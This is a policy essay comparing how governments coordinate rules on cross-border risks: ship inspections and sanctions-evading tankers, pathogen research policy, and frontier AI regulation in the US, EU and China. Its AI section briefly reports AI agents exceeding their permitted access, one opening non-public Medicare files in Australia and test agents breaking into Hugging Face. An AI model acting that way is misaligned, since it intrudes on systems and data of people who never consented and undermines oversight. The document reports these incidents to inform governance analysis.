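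The members share their inspection results. Otherwise, an owner could learn which port was laxest and send the worst ships there. This part of the problem resembles a weakest link, but a ship cannot always choose its port because goods have to reach particular places.

The Paris MoU's annual report for 2025, *Port State Control* (2026), lists how often inspectors detained ships of each flag from 2023 to 2025.

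| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Share of inspections ending in detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 29% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% |

The Marshall Islands, Liberia and Panama run the largest open registers, and their ships account for more than a third of all inspections. All three are on the Paris organisation's white list of good performers, so competition between registers has not pushed all of them to the lowest standard. This is partly because ships with a low risk rating face fewer inspections, and only ships whose flag is on the white list can have that rating. An owner saves time and money by choosing a white-listed flag, which gives a register a reason to refuse bad ships.

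The overall trend is less encouraging. Inspectors detained ships in 3.0 per cent of inspections in 2019 and 4.2 per cent in 2025, when they also banned 19 ships. The Paris organisation found no single type of defect behind the rise, but fears standards are slipping.

Detention rates do not measure safety directly, because inspectors focus on the ships they most suspect. If inspectors got better at finding dangerous ships, the rate would rise even as the fleet improved. Other regions show no common trend. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* reports a record 35,546 inspections and a falling detention rate. In the Black Sea region, the rate reached 9.07 per cent, the highest under its current inspection system, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

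Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s. Port inspections probably contributed, but so did double hulls, better navigation and stricter liability. Inspections did not prevent the loss of the *Erika*, a Maltese-flagged tanker that broke up off Brittany in 1999 even though inspectors in several ports had examined it in the preceding years. The EU then used access to its ports as leverage again, this time to phase out single-hulled tankers.

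#### Ships with no real flag

The system depends on a ship belonging to some register and sooner or later visiting a port that inspects it. Tankers carrying oil for Russia and Iran in defiance of western sanctions increasingly do neither. Some sail under the flag of a country that never registered them, or of a register that does not exist.

*False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, listed 470 falsely flagged ships at the end of 2025 and 580 by mid-2026. Windward, a ship-tracking company whose figures the article uses, identified 22 fraudulent registers and found 275 tankers using them in the second quarter of 2026. About 90 per cent of such tankers were under western sanctions. One operator had promoted a register for an uninhabited island near New Caledonia.

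Other ships use the identification numbers of scrapped ships. Lloyd's List's *Tanker identity theft cases have risen dramatically this year* (2025) found 46 tankers doing this, up from 19 a year earlier.

Many of these tankers pass along European coasts without calling at a port. The Paris MoU report warns that they may be substandard and that its inspection system does not cover them. Russia's membership of the organisation has been suspended since May 2022. These ships, known as the shadow fleet, operate mainly because of sanctions, so the fleet's growth does not show that safety inspections drove owners away. But sanctions have moved many old tankers out of reach of the safety rules. A coastal state may want both to stop the oil trade and to ensure that each passing ship has working steering and insurance, but pursuing the first aim can make the second harder.

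A false flag also has a drawback for the owner. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, explains that a falsely flagged ship is legally stateless and loses the protection a real flag gives it at sea. Western navies have used this to stop nine such tankers in just over eight weeks, according to Schuler's *Western Seizures Drive Sanctioned Tankers Back to Russian Registry* (2026). Diplomatic pressure had already led Panama and other registers to expel hundreds of sanctioned ships.

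Some owners responded by moving their ships to the Russian flag. In February 2026, Windward expected at least 120 tankers to switch within months, but it later counted about 60 in the first half of the year. Boarding a ship that openly flies the Russian flag could start a confrontation with Russia, so the last register to accept these ships is also the hardest to pressure. RUSI notes that the movement slowed after January and suggests that Russia may not want to be responsible for a decaying fleet. If one of the tankers caused a major spill, other governments would blame Russia.

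In April 2026, the IMO's legal committee approved the first international guidelines on ship registration, which it had expected to finish in 2027 (IMO, 2026). They encourage registers to check ships and their owners before accepting them. This may help honest registers, but the guidelines are not binding and fraudulent registers have no reason to follow them. RUSI proposes instead that Britain and the EU publish a list of high-risk registers, so that banks and insurers will avoid ships that use them. Like port inspection, this would work only against owners who still want to do business with the countries that make the rules. Many owners in the shadow fleet have already found other banks, insurers and customers.

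### Pathogen research

Scientists sometimes alter a virus or bacterium to learn how it might become more dangerous. Supporters hope the results will improve vaccines and give early warning of epidemics. Critics fear that an altered pathogen could escape or that someone could misuse the findings. The laboratory and its host country gain the knowledge, prestige and funding, but an epidemic could spread anywhere.

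In 2004, the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, and nine people fell ill before health workers contained it. Whether a laboratory accident caused the Covid-19 pandemic is still disputed. The risks of accidents at separate laboratories roughly add up, as they do for reactors, while the risk of theft more closely follows the weakest-link rule.

Researchers can also take their work to the country with the most convenient rules. In 2012, leading influenza scientists agreed to pause some experiments on bird flu. A year later, they said the work could resume in countries that had set conditions for it, but should wait in the United States, which had not. At that point, laboratories with American funding had to wait while others were free to proceed.

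#### American rules made through funding

The American government has mostly controlled this research by deciding what to fund. In October 2014, it paused new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Federal laboratories had reported a series of lapses that summer, including forgotten vials of smallpox found in Maryland, outside the two collections that supposedly held all the world's remaining stocks. The government asked privately funded scientists to pause too, but did not require them to. It ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

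A broader policy, written in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also called for ending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. By September, the deadlines had passed without a new policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, was still supporting risky work.

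The new policy appeared in July 2026, almost eleven months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven dangerous outcomes and could seriously harm society. Earlier policies concentrated on a list of pathogens, but this one covers any biological agent.

Scientists must first judge whether their own proposal might qualify. If it might, a committee at their institution helps assess the risks, and a single national review body then decides whether to recommend funding. The reviewers may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared harmless. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and all federal life-science funding for up to five years.

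That is a serious threat to a university that depends on federal grants, but not to a company that has never had one. The policy only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation. An earlier American law regulates laboratories that hold listed pathogens, whoever funds them, but its list is narrower than the new definition.

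The review also depends on judgement. A project needs review if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy does not put a number on this, so it is open to Kent's complaint about the Brookhaven collider that nobody has settled in advance how much risk is acceptable. Members of the review body must have no conflicts of interest, which would have satisfied one of the collider's critics. However, the agencies that fund the research set up the body, and they can ask for a faster review of work that is critical to national security.

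The policy drew mixed reactions even from people who wanted tighter control. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban, including its extension to "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. In Huxiu's Chinese account of the dispute, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long advocated stricter oversight, says the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

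About 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025 remain on hold until agencies implement the new system. Huxiu reports that roughly half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If those projects posed little danger to other countries, stopping them loses useful knowledge and adds very little safety. Agencies have until November 2026 to issue most of the guidance that could settle such cases.

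#### Other countries, and the missing minimum

Other governments regulate the same work differently. Canada requires a licence for most work with human pathogens, whoever funds it. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires official approval or registration for the more dangerous kinds. In 2012 the Dutch government used export controls to require a virologist to obtain a licence before sending a paper on bird flu to an American journal. A laboratory that would lose a grant in one country might need a licence in another and face no specific rule in a third.

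Governments could learn from these differences by comparing results, but accidents are rare, countries report them unevenly, and a government may treat a laboratory's failures as a state secret. A licensing system with few reported accidents may be safer, or its laboratories may report fewer of the accidents they have.

The United States also tries to influence laboratories abroad through its grants. It will fund foreign research that could threaten public health or security only if the laboratory can provide adequate oversight by American standards. Grants work here as port access does for ships, and they have the same weakness, because a laboratory with other funding can ignore the conditions. The policy also bans all federal funding of life-science research in "countries of concern", which officials had not yet listed when the policy came out. The ban keeps American taxpayers from paying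 for dangerous work in those countries, but it also means the United States cannot use grants to improve safety there.

No treaty sets a binding minimum for this kind of research. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids weapons but allows work for peaceful purposes, and it has no inspectors. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. WHO publishes a manual on laboratory safety, but governments don't have to follow it. The American policy calls for all countries to stop dangerous gain-of-function research but proposes no agreement committing them to it.

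The smallpox collections show that governments can accept outside inspection of even their most sensitive laboratories. That case was unusually easy, since only two countries had to admit inspectors and everyone knew which virus they were looking for. A general rule would have to cover thousands of laboratories and define which experiments are dangerous. It could start with a narrower duty, such as prompt reporting of accidents, which governments accepted for reactors within months of Chernobyl.

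### Four cases are not a success rate

These four cases don't show how often common rules work. They are here because they are well documented and differ from one another, and famous cases are not typical. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, so a reader who knew only about smallpox would expect far too much of the next campaign. An earlier global campaign against malaria failed, and one against yaws, a disfiguring skin disease, faded as cases fell and governments lost interest. The campaigns against polio and guinea worm have run for decades without eradicating either disease.

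Four cases would be weak evidence even if they had been drawn at random. If common rules succeeded only half the time, all four would still succeed one time in 16. It is also unclear what counts as a success. The nuclear conventions created a habit of reporting and peer review, but serious reactor accidents are so rare that nobody can tell from the record how many the conventions prevented.

The timing of these agreements also makes their effects hard to judge. Governments agreed on port inspections after an exceptionally large oil spill and on the notification convention after the worst reactor accident in history. The years after an exceptional disaster are likely to be calmer whatever governments do, so a rule adopted then will tend to look effective. Countries also sign most readily when the burden of compliance is light, as it was for notification. The comparison omits agreements that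 governments considered and abandoned, which may have failed because the danger was hard to control, the burden was heavy, or the country that mattered most refused to take part.

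## Frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by visiting websites and running programs. The Australian government did not learn of the incident until September, and a hearing in Sydney followed in October. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so Australians had no vote on the laws that governed how it tested and supervised its agents.

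In July, OpenAI agents being tested for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part.

The harm was limited in both cases, and neither is good evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But the Medicare incident shows that an agent built in one country can reach computers in another. Moving to a country with stricter rules would not have protected anyone's files. A government that hears of an incident three months late has also lost much of its chance to respond.

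OpenAI is one of a few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Most of these companies are in the United States and China. Americans have argued since 2025 over which level of government should regulate them.

### States act before Congress

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal law to replace them. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reports that state lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties had campaigned against it.

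California passed the first state law on frontier AI that September. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*. The Illinois law covers, among other things, a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

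It is surprising that California went first. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all headquartered there, and the state has about 0.5 per cent of the world's people. In the example of the 50 jurisdictions, a host with so much to gain and so small a share of the danger would have been permissive.

One explanation is that SB 53 imposes only a light burden, since it requires plans and reports but does not forbid anyone to build a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. OpenAI had warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, though Newsom gave other reasons for his veto. A government may also care about people outside its borders or want credit for acting first, and the simple model leaves out both motives.

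The Trump administration then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

In February 2026, the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

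Colorado passed a law in 2024 on the use of AI in important decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC also argues that a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Even if that is right, a state that fears a lawsuit or the loss of federal money may give way without a ruling. Nobody will now learn how the Utah bill or the original Colorado law would have worked.

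### The FRONTIER Act

Only an act of Congress can settle whether federal law will preempt, or displace, state AI laws. The White House asked for one in March 2026, calling for a single national standard instead of "fifty discordant ones", according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026).

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to the preemption. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling."

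Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill divides developers into three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
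| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to assess the precautions |

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require new evidence. These orders could cover a model that a company was still developing or using internally. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so a law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to it.

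The verifier has to judge whether precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This provides the kind of advance test that Kent found missing at Brookhaven. But the result depends on whose benefits and whose risks the verifier counts. A verifier who counted benefits to customers worldwide but harm only to Americans could approve a model whose risks to the world outweighed its benefits.

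Enforcement under the FRONTIER Act looks stronger than under American water law, where Sigman found that rivers got dirtier downstream after the upstream state took over the permits. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in could seek penalties, so a state at risk from a developer's carelessness would not have to rely on the developer's home state to enforce the law.

Foreign governments would get no such role. Developers would send incident reports to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could ask to receive them too. The summary includes no duty to inform another country whose systems an agent had entered, so Australia's warning might not have come any earlier under an American law of this kind.

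### Whether states may be stricter

As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, making the federal rule in those areas a maximum as well as a minimum. Trahan's summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets.

On 19 November, Trahan published a plan for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

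Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, which helps Trahan's version, but President Trump could still veto it. Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress might pass a bipartisan law before the end of the year, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). At a panel in Washington nine days later, a state lawmaker and a privacy advocate did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, and an industry representative questioned how comprehensive any law would be. Keith (2026) gives their reasons in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

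A federal floor is hard to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another. One state might require incident reports within a day but exempt models that a company uses only internally, while another might allow a week and exempt nothing. Someone would have to decide which of these laws is more protective than the federal one, or whether to compare them clause by clause.

The technology industry says it prefers a single standard because a patchwork of state laws is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that most of this is extra tax revenue that the group, using its own assumptions, attributes to faster adoption of AI. The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only a few concern catastrophic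 risk. Its head, Matt Schruers, worries most about smaller businesses. His concern is reasonable for fifty different laws on chatbots or hiring software, which many small companies sell, but weaker for laws whose main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million.

### How the governors would divide the work

Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, began forming a bipartisan group of governors on AI in October, arguing that states could not wait for federal action. Sloan (2026), in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, noted that the states had done more than the federal government but had limited power over a global technology.

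The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) announced the group's principles on 22 November. Under these principles, the federal government would deal with national and international risks from AI development. States would govern how people and organisations use AI in areas that states already oversee, and would protect consumers, workers and children. *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious incidents.

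Oates would have divided the work in much the same way. If Utah bans chatbots from its classrooms and Maryland allows them, each policy affects that state's own pupils, and other states can compare the results. But if a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the harm would spread beyond the state that licensed the model.

Some of the lawmakers behind state frontier AI bills also want federal rules. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, calls the states "laboratories of democracy", a phrase that goes back to Brandeis, but wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He said of a proposed three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Daniel Didech, a state representative in Illinois, told Capitol News Illinois that a robust federal rule would be better than fifty state ones, but that federal inaction had left the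 states no choice. Both treat the state laws as a stopgap, which is a good reason not to remove them before a federal law is in place.

The distinction between developing AI and using it will not always separate shared harms from local ones. A business in one state may deploy an AI agent that damages computers in another, in which case the first state would be regulating a use that harms its neighbours. It would be safer to divide regulatory responsibility by where the damage can occur.

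Giving Washington responsibility for the shared risks also solves only part of the problem. Suppose a disaster killed people worldwide in proportion to population. If each government cared only about its own residents, California would count about 0.5 per cent of the deaths, the United States about 4 per cent and China about 17 per cent. Moving the decision from Sacramento to Washington would make the deciding government count roughly eight times as many lives, but it would still have no selfish reason to count the other 96 per cent. The United States' share of the economic damage would be larger, since it produces about a quarter of the world's output.

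### When strict rules spill over

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that strict state rules, like lax ones, affect outsiders. Training a frontier model takes months, and a developer cannot train a separate version for each state. If New York requires a change in training, people in Texas get the changed model although they never voted for New York's legislators. The sponsor of New York's RAISE Act said it would protect "everyone in the city, state, country, and world", which Frazier treats as an admission that the state meant to govern people beyond its borders.

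Frazier thinks the Constitution forbids this, though he acknowledges that courts and scholars disagree about which clause forbids it and how far the ban extends. The Supreme Court gave his view little support in 2023, when it upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens. Most of the affected farms were in other states, but the court declined to adopt a general rule against state laws that have such effects outside the state.

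The economic part of his argument is sounder. Suppose a safety rule costs the country 100. The state where the developers are based bears 51 of this in lost jobs and taxes, and each of the other 49 states bears 1 in higher prices. The rule prevents an expected harm of 60, spread evenly, so every state gains 1.2. A state with no developers comes out 0.2 ahead and adopts the rule, but the country as a whole loses 40. That state ignores the costs to other states, as a reckless host ignores the risks to them, but the result is too much regulation instead of too little.

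Outsiders can do more about the spillover from strict rules than about the spillover from lax ones. A developer that finds Illinois's rules intolerable can stop doing business there, though it loses its Illinois customers, but someone in Illinois cannot avoid an epidemic by declining to buy a model. A legislature can also repeal a costly rule, although repeal does not make up for the time people spent without a useful product. A strict rule about training gives outsiders some added safety along with the added cost, while a lax host jurisdiction may expose them to danger without any benefit.

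Frazier's observation about training also weakens the case for states as laboratories, as he intends. If California requires a precaution and developers build it into the one model they sell everywhere, no state without it remains for comparison. States can still learn from one another about classroom chatbots, and perhaps about which kind of audit finds the most problems. But under Trahan's floor, the strictest large state might in practice set the training rules for the whole country.

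Frazier would rather have companies run the experiments, with competition and supervised trials as checks on them. He leaves aside the danger that these experiments pose to people who have no say in them. Australians had no vote in the company that ran the Medicare agent, just as Texans had no vote in New York. If it is wrong for a legislature to impose costs on people who cannot vote for it, a company needs a better reason to impose risks on them.

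### Four ways the rivalry could end

Countries have no shared legislature to choose a floor or a ceiling for regulation. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe four possible outcomes of regulatory rivalry in their summary for ProMarket. The last column of the table adds what each outcome would mean for a danger that crosses borders.

| Outcome | What governments and companies do | Effect on a shared danger |
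|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Each country makes its own rules and tolerates some evasion | The most careless host still endangers everyone |
| Harmonization | Countries agree on common rules or accept one another's | Risk falls among members, if the common rules are good |
| Unilateral imposition | Companies everywhere follow one large market's strict rules | Risk falls if the rules cover how companies build and test models |
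| Fragmentation | Countries insist on separate systems, and companies leave some markets | Separate products do not stop an attack or an epidemic at the border |

Lancieri and his co-authors expect a partial version of the last outcome. They think governments will insist on controlling matters such as data centres and training data, and will cooperate only where they benefit. In the full article, they also predict some harmonization within clubs of like-minded countries.

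A club of countries helps against accidents even if some countries stay out. But countries with similar rules are the easiest to bring together, and the country whose rules worry them most is likely to stay out. Caparrós and Finus proved that a treaty without that country achieves little when the danger is a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful country determines how safe everyone is.

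Their model also assumes that governments want to protect their own citizens from products sold to them. A country can do this by keeping a product out, as China did with Google and Meta, but it cannot keep out the consequences of an AI model that someone uses abroad.

### Whether developers move to lax hosts

Many people expect AI developers to practise what Thierer calls innovation arbitrage. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of United Nations University, warns in the university's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to countries with fewer rules, but he gives no example of one that has done so.

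Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* points to companies leaving Delaware, such as Tesla and SpaceX, which moved their legal homes to Texas after it became easier to reincorporate elsewhere. It predicts that AI will make firms even more mobile, because agents can work from any data centre. But moving a frontier laboratory is harder than changing a company's state of incorporation, which can be done by filing papers, because the laboratory needs electricity, chips and researchers in the new place.

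Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, claims the reverse, that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, where reviews have found that effects on competitiveness are generally small. This is a reason to doubt that modest safety rules will drive developers away, but it is weaker evidence about a rule that could delay a valuable model by a year.

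Abiri also argues that a government gains little by dropping safety rules to win a race, since the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. But so small a gap could also support the worry that a country that slows down alone may soon fall behind.

The best-documented evasion is of US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Chinese developers stayed in China but rented computing power on those chips in other countries. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026. A week later, the department placed trade restrictions on seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre firm accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The export ban threatened the developers' business far more than a duty to publish a safety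 plan would, so their behaviour is a better guide to how firms would respond to a strict rule than to a mild one.

Companies can also withhold products from a jurisdiction, as Meta and Apple did when they delayed or avoided launching some AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. This disadvantages European customers and puts pressure on European regulators, but it does not change where the models are developed.

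### Access to markets and certified countries

The European Union has some power over developers based elsewhere because they want its customers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the European market. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Since companies prefer to build one model for the whole world, a precaution they adopt for Europe may protect people elsewhere too. Lancieri and his co-authors compare this to Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them.

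Like port inspection, conditions on market access affect only those who want to enter. A developer with enough customers elsewhere can ignore them, and so can a military laboratory. A model can also do damage before anyone tries to sell it.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed extending the same pressure to governments. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions whose laws and regulators met an agreed minimum, and leave each to supervise its own companies. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions and could stop exporting chips and other inputs to them. International bodies already audit governments' oversight of aviation in this way.

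Marwala proposes that countries accept one another's safety certificates. If every government had to accept every certificate, developers could seek out the least demanding certifier, as some shipowners seek out the least demanding registry. Trager and colleagues would address this problem by having someone check the certifiers.

The scheme resembles the trade sanctions in the Montreal Protocol and would become more effective as more countries joined. It would be hard to start without the United States or China. Each could threaten to cut off countries that adopted the scheme, and China has a huge home market and an expanding chip industry. Inspectors would also face pressure to certify a powerful country with poor controls, because refusing would disrupt so much trade. The certificate would cover only civilian AI, but governments may take their greatest risks in military projects.

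### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which host most frontier developers, have begun to talk. Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that a new forum would meet by November. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

Before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims of the talks included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the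 meeting included this agreement.

A channel for reporting incidents is a good place to begin, as early warning of reactor accidents was after Chernobyl. The military understanding is more ambitious but less secure, because each side might gain from letting machines make faster decisions and neither has agreed to let the other verify compliance.

Bargaining between two governments is also simpler than bargaining among fifty. In the geoengineering games, teams made payments more often in pairs than in groups of six. But if deaths were spread by population, the United States and China would suffer only about 21 per cent of them, so a deal that suited both could still leave everyone else with more risk than they would accept. A channel between Washington and Beijing also would not alert Australia to the next incident on one of its portals.

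### A common minimum without a world regulator

Events have supported Thierer's objection that some nations would hold out against a global AI authority. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The authority's power would also be a problem, because finding every dangerous training run would require it to monitor data centres in every country, and someone would have to stop it from abusing what it learned.

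A minimum rule does not require such an authority. Countries could agree, for example, that anyone training a model above a certain size must have an independent assessment, protect the model against theft, and promptly warn any country that an incident affects. Each country would write this into its own law and could go further. Other countries would apply pressure through trade, as they do with ships. Inspectors from Trager's organisation would inspect governments' oversight but could not close a laboratory.

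This reply answers the objection about power better than the objection about holdouts. No trade restriction can force a nuclear-armed country to stop a secret project it considers vital. But the rule would make accidents less likely. A country deciding whether to join would have to weigh that benefit against the risk of a holdout gaining a military or commercial lead. That risk depends on how much the rule would slow members down. Incident reports and security measures would slow them very little. A long pause would slow them far more, and Thierer's argument is strongest in that case.

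### Few developers, scarce chips

A common rule is easier to enforce when few parties have to follow it. Training a frontier model currently takes large numbers of advanced chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a Dutch company is the only source of the machines that print their finest patterns. There is no comparable bottleneck for modifying a virus.

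Chips therefore give a few governments some control over which countries can develop frontier AI, though those governments may not use it. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that a Republican committee chairman released in November. None of the chips had shipped by then. The approvals followed months of lobbying by Nvidia. A government that profits from selling chips has a reason to relax the export rules that other countries depend on.

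Scarcity may also be temporary. Suppose each developer that can train a dangerous model has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident each year.

| Developers able to train such a model | Yearly chance of at least one accident | The same, if a common rule halves each developer's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |

The rule keeps the risk fairly low with five developers, but a hundred developers following it would endanger the world far more than five would without it. As capable models take less computation to train, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations will also miss more and more of them. According to its summary, the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the bill's thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

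### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot undo the release. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so controls on chips limit its use much less than they limit training.

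Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers look for flaws the developer missed, lets a hospital use the model without sending patients' records to another company, and makes customers less dependent on a few large firms. For a model that cannot do much harm, these are good reasons to leave the decision about publishing to developers and countries.

A single release of a dangerous model gives everyone access to it. If nine developers restrict a model that can help someone make a pathogen and a tenth publishes an equally capable one, the nine developers' restrictions no longer protect anyone from that use. The tenth developer is a free driver, like the nation that wants the most geoengineering, and it may simply have misjudged a danger that the other nine judged correctly. Theft creates nearly the same problem, since a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy.

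Accidents during training become less likely even if only nine developers out of ten show restraint. To prevent the publication or theft of model weights, a common minimum standard has to cover the most permissive or careless developer before the weights get out. Rules that bind only the leading developers can still delay the first release if weaker developers are months behind. Governments could use that time to improve defences, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA and fixing vulnerable software, which would help even if someone later published the model.
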